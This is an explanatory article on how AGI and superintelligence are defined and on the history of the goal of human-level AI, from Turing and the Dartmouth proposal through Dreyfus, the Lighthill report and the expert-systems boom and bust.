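# Definitions of AGI and superintelligence, and the history of the goal since 1950

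## What do "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean, and what must a definition settle?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), often just "superintelligence", means one that far exceeds people in virtually all of them. Researchers set out to build machines with human-level intelligence in the 1950s, before either name existed. Most of their successors gave up that goal for more modest projects, but several of the largest AI companies now pursue it openly.

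Neither term has an agreed definition. *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says "AGI" is controversial partly because people mean different things by "human-level intelligence", and partly because there is no universally accepted test, which makes any claim to have built AGI hard to verify.

### Basic vocabulary

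An AI system is narrow if it is made for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. Examples are Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It can then write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. The best-known product that uses such models is OpenAI's ChatGPT. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. A developer can therefore change what a system does without changing the model inside it.

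An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers make agents by giving a general-purpose model tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. They call these tools, and the code that connects them to the model, "scaffolding". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

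### Generality and level of performance

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Performance is how well it does them, and a system can be high in one and low in the other. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person but can do almost nothing else. The early versions of ChatGPT could attempt nearly any task a user could put into words, but did many of them badly.

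*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) turned this distinction into a grid. It sorts existing systems by their level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that passes tasks to human workers |
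| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this cell is ASI) |

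Morris and colleagues place a calculator at Level 0 despite its speed, because that level is for tools that involve no AI. They rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so a "Competent AGI" must at least match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks but may be far better on some. In September 2023 they judged the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so the models' overall rating was "Emerging AGI". Researchers call this mix of strengths and weaknesses a jagged profile.

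The grid has only two columns, "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised this choice as too crude and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should make up the test and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent across tasks and nobody denies that people are generally intelligent. Under their scheme, it is much easier to show that a system falls short of a given level than that it has reached it. A tester can rule the system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, but can't confirm the level by listing successes, because the list is never complete.

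### The choices behind a definition

Short definitions of AGI usually leave a lot unspecified. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Other definitions leave other parameters unspecified, and six choices come up repeatedly.

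A definition must settle whether physical tasks count. Most definitions leave them out. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) excludes motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure a mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". However, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of that paper's thirty-three authors, once listed cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among five tests for AGI. His test is a variant of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Morris and colleagues take a middle position, in which physical skill makes a system more general but AGI does not require it. They allow that a system might need a body to learn enough about the world for some mental tasks, but the body would then be a means of reaching AGI and not part of its definition.

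A definition must also settle the comparator, the person or group against whom testers measure the system. The choice is a convention, and each choice gives a different threshold. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools. That is a fair objection to the bare phrase, but it has less force against a definition that names its sample, as several now do. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks require knowledge that people mostly acquire by adulthood and at school. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so its English prose is compared with that of literate,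 fluent adults. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 explainer from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sets the bar at expert-level work, including complex projects that last for months. Some forecasters set it higher still, at the level of the best human professionals in virtually every mental task.

Once the comparator is fixed, a definition still needs a required level of performance and a rule for handling weak spots. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and report a separate score for each. They consider performance below the human median in any faculty a significant weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues also use ten abilities, but add the scores together, with each ability worth 10 points and only a full 100 counting as AGI. A system with perfect marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score 90, which could seem close to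 AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead in this way, and recommend publishing all ten scores beside it.

A definition must settle whether it matters how a system produces its results. The philosopher John Searle coined the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands things. Morris and colleagues set this question aside because scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine, and because what a machine can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects on the world. Burnell and colleagues also look at what a system accomplishes and take no position on the mechanism. Satisfying either framework therefore doesn't show whether a system understands anything.

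The definitions disagree more sharply about autonomy. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a program that only answers prompts would seem to fall short. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate scale, from a person doing everything to an agent acting alone, and they regard a system's place on it as a decision for designers and users. On their account, someone could build an AGI and use it only as a tool. Many popular definitions don't address autonomy. Aguilera Briones considers this a defect because it leaves unclear whether answering prompts is enough to qualify.

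The last choice concerns learning. The roboticist Murray Shanahan made it central to his definition, which Morris and colleagues quote: an AGI is not specialised but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Morris and colleagues agree that the ability to learn new skills is essential, since nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. But "learning" can mean several things. A language model can pick up a new rule from examples in a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. Developers can also retrain the model, which is slow and requires human work. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions built on transfer to new tasks for invoking learning without defining its mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues specify that a system must have lasting storage of new experience. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) 0 out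 of 10 for this, a condition they call "amnesia".

### One system, several verdicts

A system could write code as well as the top tenth of professional programmers but forget each conversation as soon as it ends. It could also lack a body, and so be unable to make coffee.

An AI system that writes code at an expert level but can do nothing else is an expert narrow AI. If it can also draft contracts, explain physics and plan budgets, and is at least as good as the median person with the relevant skill at most mental tasks, it meets the performance requirement for "Competent AGI" on the Google DeepMind scale. The scale also requires the ability to learn new skills, so whether the system qualifies depends on whether learning within a single conversation counts.

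If physical tasks count as essential, the same system fails because it cannot use a coffee machine. If only mental tasks count, but the comparison is with the leading professional in each field rather than the median skilled adult, it fails in law, physics and accounting. Compared with an ordinary adult, it easily passes the coding test, since few adults can program. Because of its amnesia, it gets none of the 10 points for memory storage on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, so it cannot score above 90 and is not AGI, however much its other abilities improve. And if AGI means what Searle meant by strong AI, none of these results shows whether the system qualifies.

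Autonomy can depend on the system built around a model as well as on the model itself. As described, the program waits for requests, so it falls outside OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems". If a developer put the same model in scaffolding that let it take on a project and work alone overnight, the resulting system might qualify.

The developer could treat the amnesia similarly, by having the system write notes to a file and read them at the start of every conversation. Two groups of researchers would probably disagree about whether those notes count as memory. Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate the whole system, including built-in tools, so the notes would count. They concede that this is awkward, rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", meaning the use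 of a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that looking up records is no substitute for memory that takes in experience and builds on it. More testing could narrow the dispute by showing how well the notes work in practice, but it could not settle which group is right about what to count.

These differences also affect forecasts and policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. The report also cites policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations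 varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Three families of definition

Definitions of AGI fall roughly into three families, according to what a tester would have to measure. The first is based on the ability to learn. Its best-known advocate, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. The second is based on how a system's abilities compare with those of a human mind, and the third on the work the system can do.

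Other writers group the definitions differently. Aguilera Briones has five families, plus the position of refusing to set any threshold, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* has four. Some definitions fit more than one group. Morris and colleagues, for example, compare systems with people but also require learning. The three-way division is coarse, but it separates measurements that can give opposite results for the same machine.

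| Family | What a tester measures | Sample definition |
|---|---|---|
| Learning ability | How efficiently the system acquires new skills | Chollet: efficient skill acquisition on unfamiliar tasks |
| Match with human minds | How its mental abilities compare with a person's | Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" |
| Work done | Which jobs or tasks it can do, and how well | OpenAI: better than humans at "most economically valuable work" |

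## What did the founders of AI set out to build, and when did they expect it?

The researchers who founded AI in the 1950s described the machines they hoped to build, and several of them said when they expected to succeed. They answered few of the questions that a definition of AGI has to answer.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and that if those followed ordinary usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll. He thought that absurd, so he proposed replacing the question with a game.

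In Turing's game, an interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with them, and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the contest is between a machine and a human being. This version is roughly what people now mean by the Turing test.

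Typed messages hide a player's looks and voice, so the game tests only intellectual ability. Turing also liked that an interrogator can ask about almost any human activity. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of two five-digit numbers. The sample answer to the sum comes after a 30-second pause and is wrong by 100. Later in the paper, he explained that a machine playing the game well would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

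Passing Turing's game counts for more than failing it because, as he conceded, a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and lose for that reason. He called this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anybody if a machine could play well. He was less impressed by an argument from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it actually felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody can know that other people think either. He suspected Jefferson would change his mind about a machine that could defend its sonnet line by line under questioning.

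Turing had a mathematical reason to believe that one machine could do so many different tasks. A digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any other machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. Engineers can therefore handle each new task by writing a new program instead of building a new machine.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, programmers could make a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the machine could meet this standard even if interrogators identified it more often than not. The storage, about 125 megabytes, was some 6,000 times what the Manchester computer had in 1950, and ordinary home computers had it by 2000. No program had met the conversational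 part of the forecast by then, though large language models later did far better at such tests.

Turing calculated that sixty people writing code at his own pace would need the full fifty years to finish the program. He wanted a faster way, so he suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through signals that worked as rewards and punishments. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He hoped machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He didn't know whether to start by teaching them chess or by giving them sense organs and teaching them spoken English, and recommended trying both.

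### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding application of August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). Its four signatories were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire; Marvin Minsky of Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information. They asked for ten men to spend two months on the subject in the summer of 1956.

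The project rested on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and everything else that makes up intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and colleagues wanted machines to use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Their seven research topics ranged from networks of artificial neurons to the role of randomness in creative thought. They acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too small and slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

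The Dartmouth proposal offered "a significant advance" on one or more of its listed problems if the right people worked on them together. A University of Sydney (2024) article overstates this by describing the scientists as convinced that they could solve machine intelligence in a single summer.

The participants in the Dartmouth workshop did not really work together. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) that the Rockefeller Foundation paid only half of what the organisers had requested. Hertog, in the Dartmouth alumni magazine, puts the request at $14,000. The participants also came at different times and kept to their own research. Some useful work still followed. McCarthy thought of alpha-beta pruning, a way for a chess program to skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move. Minsky's idea for a program that proves geometry theorems led to a project at IBM,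 and McCarthy's frustration with the programming language written for that project led him to propose a new one, Lisp, in 1958. McCarthy had hoped the workshop would bring a breakthrough towards human-level AI, but it did not. He thought its main result was the idea of AI as a branch of science.

### Programs for solving problems in general

By McCarthy's account, the stars of the workshop were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who stayed only a few days. With J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Checking every possible chain of steps would have taken far too long, so the program used heuristics, or rules of thumb about which steps looked promising. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon &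 Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, its proof of Theorem 2.85 was new and better than the one in the book.

Newell, Shaw and Simon used theorem proving as a test case for a theory of how people solve problems. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), published in a psychology journal, says such a theory should predict how well a person does on a given task and explain which mental processes the person uses. That aim affects how to judge the Logic Theorist's score. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus noted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without using heuristics. Wang's program was better at proving theorems, but it wasn't a model of how people think.

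The name of the trio's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS) of 1959, reflected their ambition. They separated the method of solving problems from the facts about any one problem. A user described a starting point, a goal and the permitted moves, or operators, and GPS applied the same procedure whatever the subject. In this procedure, called means-ends analysis, GPS found a difference between the present state and the goal, then chose an operator that would remove it. If something blocked that operator, removing the obstacle became a new goal.

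The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle that GPS could solve. Three disks sit on peg A, the largest at the bottom. The solver must get them all to peg C, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Means-ends analysis can go like this:

1. The most important difference is that the large disk is on A and should be on C. The operator that would remove this difference is "move the large disk to C".
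2. The two smaller disks block that move, so the program sets itself the subgoal of getting both of them onto B.
3. The medium disk has to go to B first, but the small disk is on top of it. The program moves the small disk to C out of the way.
4. It moves the medium disk to B and puts the small disk on top of it, which completes the subgoal.
5. It moves the large disk to C.
6. The medium disk is now the most important difference. The program moves the small disk to A, the medium disk to C and finally the small disk to C.

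That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. The small disk goes to C in step 3 and has to leave again in step 4, so a program that only made moves towards the final position would get stuck.

The same procedure can turn one logical formula into another. The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a record of GPS doing this through a series of numbered goals. At one point the program rejects a subgoal because it is no easier than an earlier goal. This check helps keep the program from getting stuck in a loop.

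Hanoi suits the method because the differences fall into an obvious order. On harder problems, a program often cannot tell which move will help and must try the alternatives, the replies to each of them, and so on. With *b* choices at every turn, looking *n* turns ahead means examining *bⁿ* sequences. The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers (draughts) and 30 in chess. Looking ten turns ahead then produces about 282 million sequences in checkers and 590 trillion in chess. A computer that examined a million sequences a second would need about five minutes for checkers and nearly nineteen years for chess. A computer thirty times as fast could search only one turn further in chess in the same time.

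Researchers call this combinatorial explosion. According to a textbook extract on Taylor & Francis's website, it is the reason GPS never got beyond simple problems. Heuristics reduce the number of branches, but one crude enough to save much time may also eliminate the best move.

### The forecasts

Simon and Newell were confident that heuristics would be enough. They made their case in a 1957 lecture, published the next year and quoted at length in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist. The lecture distinguished well-structured problems, which a known calculation can solve, from ill-structured ones such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy. Simon and Newell said computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems too, but warned that successful examples were "still very few". They predicted that in a "visible future"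 the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". They gave no date for that, but gave one for four more specific achievements.

Simon went further in 1965, and Minsky made a similar forecast in 1967. The most extreme forecast appeared in November 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him, so the quote is poor evidence of what he believed.

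| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Missed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra open since the 1930s |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed. By the 1990s some listeners mistook David Cope's program's imitations of Bach for the real thing, but critics never agreed on a date |
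| Simon and Newell, 1957: most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | 1967 | Missed. Many psychologists took up computer models, but most theories did not take this form |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be capable of "doing any work a man can do" | 1985 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: researchers will have substantially solved the problem of creating AI | "Within a generation", so roughly the 1990s | Missed |
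| Minsky as quoted in *Life*, 1970: a machine will have an average person's general intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed. Minsky disputed the quotation |

When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon for a reference to the chess forecast, in an email exchange headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right that a computer would beat the chess champion, but it happened thirty years later than he predicted. The music and psychology forecasts are harder to judge, because the first depends on critics' taste and the second on what counts as a statement about a program.

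Some colleagues teased them at the time. A *Letter to the Editor* in the journal that printed the lecture advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and "Never make negative predictions".

### Dreyfus's criticism and the replies

The most sustained criticism came from inside RAND, where Newell and Shaw worked. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to assess its AI research.

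In game playing, problem solving and machine translation, Dreyfus saw early success on easy cases followed by very slow progress. Pattern recognition, the fourth main branch of the field, had not had even the easy successes. The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and, he wrote, had not improved since. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but programs still could not choose the right word from context. One admirer had praised a program for finding a geometry proof that mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that it was already attributed to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. He said that calling each small success a step towards the goal was like the first man to climb a tree claiming progress towards the moon.

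Dreyfus's explanation was that people and programs solve problems in different ways. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended, or that one side of the board looks weak, and only then starts calculating. Dreyfus argued that cues on the edge of awareness draw the player's attention to the rook, and that the player does not check the pieces one at a time, even unconsciously. He thought people can also tell what is essential in a problem and tolerate ambiguity, and that digital computers could not reproduce these abilities. In his view, further progress in areas that depended on them would need a different kind of machine, for which the brain was the only existing model.

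Papert's reply was long and angry, and parts of it are convincing. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus kept treating the failure of one method as proof that every method would fail. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. Dreyfus thought a machine could calculate far enough ahead to play checkers well, but not chess. Papert replied that this was a difference of degree, because even in checkers, searching every sequence twenty moves deep was far beyond any computer. Papert answered the charge of stagnation by comparing AI with aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes and later engineers worked on specialised problems. An outsider could mistake this change for a lack of progress.

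Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that his sentence had described the programs of 1965 and was not a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but the loss still counted against his wider argument that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do.

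Both men were partly right. Dreyfus had good reason to doubt the ten-year forecasts, all of which failed. But Deep Blue, a digital computer, won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, with no equivalent of the marginal awareness Dreyfus described. It could do so because computers had become vastly more powerful. Papert had seen that possibility, but he had not shown that the same approach would work for language or common sense. Dreyfus's example of choosing a word from its context remained a hard problem for decades.

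### What the founders would have counted as success

The founders left no agreed test for the goal as a whole. McCarthy described AI as the attempt to get machines to act in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being, and Minsky described it as making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives both descriptions. Both men took human beings as the standard, but neither said which human beings, or how many different things the machine had to do.

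Their forecasts filled these gaps in different ways. Turing required a machine to converse about as well as an ordinary person. Simon's 1965 forecast was about work and, taken literally, included plumbing as well as accountancy. The standard in the chess forecast was the best player in the world, while the machine in *Life* needed only average intelligence. Newell and Simon wanted GPS to match a person's steps as well as the person's answers. These differences are early versions of the disagreements between today's definitions of AGI, but the founders don't seem to have treated these standards as rival goals.

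One reason may be that they expected the different abilities to arrive together. People who are good at chess or mathematics can usually also hold a conversation and plan a journey, so a machine that played like a champion looked like good evidence of a machine that could think. But the 1957 predictions did not require one machine to have several abilities. Three separate programs could have won the chess title, proved the theorem and written the music, each without any ability outside its own field. The fourth prediction was about the form that psychologists' theories would take, not about what any one machine could do.

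In 2006, fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy wrote that AI's greatest successes had come from programs for particular tasks, and that none of these programs had general common sense. Chess programs, he wrote, "do not know that they are chess programs". He still saw no widely accepted plan for reaching human-level AI.

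## Why did most researchers drop the goal, and how did it return as "AGI"?

The shift to specialised programs that McCarthy described in 2006 had begun more than thirty years earlier. In 1973 a British funding body published a survey that judged general machine intelligence to be as distant as ever. In the 1980s companies found they could make money from programs with detailed knowledge of one subject. A few projects kept the founders' goal, and the researchers who revived it after 2000 called it "artificial general intelligence", or AGI.

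### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research. The leading centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, also wanted expensive American computers. The Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The Council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

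Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A, "Advanced Automation", aimed to replace people with machines in practical tasks such as reading printed characters. Category C used computers to study the central nervous system, for example by modelling how people see or remember. Category B, "Building Robots", covered machines that imitated human abilities without doing anything useful. Lighthill's "robots" included chess programs and a program that conversed about toy blocks. He called B the "bridge" category because he thought it was justified mainly by what it could contribute to A and C. Attempts to build a general problem solver fell into B, so in his scheme they had no purpose of their own.

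Lighthill's main technical argument was about combinatorial explosion, the problem that had defeated the General Problem Solver (GPS). He applied it to knowledge, arguing that as a program stores more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster. There are 1,140 ways to choose three facts from 20, but about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000. A method that works for a few blocks on a table may therefore be useless in an ordinary kitchen.

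Heuristics could reduce the search, but Lighthill pointed out that people had to supply them. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. They looked a few moves ahead and scored each position with a formula their programmers had built from human knowledge of chess. In his view, the computer added speed to intelligence that people had supplied. He thought Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, worked well because its makers had put so much detailed chemistry into it. Programs succeeded in narrow subjects when people had given them enough knowledge, while general programs disappointed. He concluded that a general-purpose program, the field's "coveted long-term goal", was as distant as ever.

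Some researchers thought Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, the program that talked about blocks, had improved the field's prospects. It could carry out commands, answer questions about what it had done and ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. Lighthill admired it, but noted that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a table top, and he expected combinatorial explosion to block anything much wider. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Winograd himself later said the famous dialogue was carefully scripted and SHRDLU never worked reliably even in its own small world.

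Lighthill predicted that AI would break up over the next 25 years. Work in category A would join engineering and computer science, work in category C would join psychology and neurobiology, and category B would lose its prestige and then its funding.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for "Basic research" into the principles behind intelligent behaviour. He saw no reason why this research needed a practical use or a connection with the brain. He also said that AI researchers had known about combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics in response. In his view, it did not matter that people supplied the heuristics, because working out how to express and use such knowledge was a large part of the research. Nobody could yet tell whether heuristics would cope with a very large store of facts.

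Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels. Aircraft designers and biologists who study bird flight both rely on aerodynamics, a theory that can be tested in wind tunnels. Michie wanted a similar theory of intelligence that could be tested with robots and chess programs. He admitted that the theory was still primitive.

McCarthy, at Stanford, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill's categories left out what should be AI's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving independently of its applications and of how people or animals do it. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used conventional engineering and outperformed human pilots. McCarthy answered that radio signals guided that system to a straight, clear runway, but that an aircraft would need AI if it had to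 find a dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from a road and avoid the cows on it.

Two of the replies in the *Lighthill Report* were friendlier to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for that work. The Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell, in *Brain boxes* (2025), places Longuet-Higgins firmly on Lighthill's side, though he also had some sympathy for Sutherland's defence of basic research.

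The critics were right that Lighthill's definitions excluded their main question, but none of them could point to a general program that worked. McCarthy conceded that researchers often got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program did it. He also complained that inventors of general schemes, including GPS, had made predictions that failed. He thought one such scheme would probably succeed eventually, but wished the inventors would be more guarded until then. McCarthy himself lost a £250 bet on progress in computer chess by 1978.

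Lighthill also reported that researchers generally thought it unrealistic to expect a highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and nobody built one. He was less reliable about particular tasks, writing that machine recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

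### Did funding collapse in the 1970s?

Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. According to an overview accompanying the online edition of the *Lighthill Report*, academics and the Council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, until a 1982 review led to new funding under the government's Alvey programme. Lighthill's survey was probably not the only cause. Even Sutherland thought that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum at once.

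Historians also question how independent Lighthill was. Bushell cites Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which found that Lighthill received strong guidance about what the Council expected. Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writing that the Council commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

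Haigh argues that the international "AI winter" of 1974 to 1980, which many histories describe as a period of low funding and low confidence, is a myth. The laboratories at MIT and Stanford depended on the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, and in 1973 Congress barred it from funding work without a direct military purpose. Those laboratories may well have suffered, but the wider field grew. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when it included one in eleven ACM members.

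These figures include people interested in AI of any kind, so they do not show how many were trying to build a general intelligence. Research from the period suggests that this goal became less common even as the field grew. When AI researchers applied the new mathematics of computational complexity to planning, learning and reasoning, they found that the central problems were NP-complete or worse. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that is guaranteed to stay fast as the problems get bigger, so progress would have to come from methods that worked only in some cases. Researchers also concluded that even simple tasks, such as following a short conversation, required a lot of background knowledge, so they shifted effort from powerful methods of reasoning to ways of representing facts.

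### Expert systems and the winter that followed

The need to give programs knowledge led to a business in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by applying rules taken from that specialist. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped create Dendral, was their leading promoter. His group also built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and then removed its medical rules to leave an empty "shell" that could hold rules about other subjects.

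According to Haigh, a "knowledge engineer" filled such a shell by interviewing an expert, writing down candidate rules and running the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the judgement of a highly skilled professional.

The most celebrated example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer manufacturer DEC. Customers could order DEC's VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and someone had to turn each order into a complete configuration that the factory could build. The first version of XCON did this with 480 rules. Accounts of the time said it eliminated a long review and testing process and cut months from delivery times. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved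 it more than $40 million a year.

XCON could only configure computers. This narrow scope helped DEC because it kept the number of combinations manageable, let a small team collect the necessary rules, and made the savings easy to measure. A program with a little common sense about everything would have been much harder to build and sell. Companies and governments therefore had good reason to pay for narrow systems, whatever researchers thought about the long-term goal.

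The boom still ended badly. Expert systems were meant to replace scarce experts, but they needed specialists to maintain them. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff for this work. Haigh explains that most companies could not afford such teams or find enough people with the right skills.

The term "AI winter" dates from this boom. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which military projects failed, start-ups went bankrupt, funding disappeared and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He said some people called this the AI winter, by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. Much of it came true. The Pentagon gave up its flagship project for a self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems shrank. By 2010 English-language books mentioned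 artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak. Neural network researchers called their field machine learning or pattern recognition.

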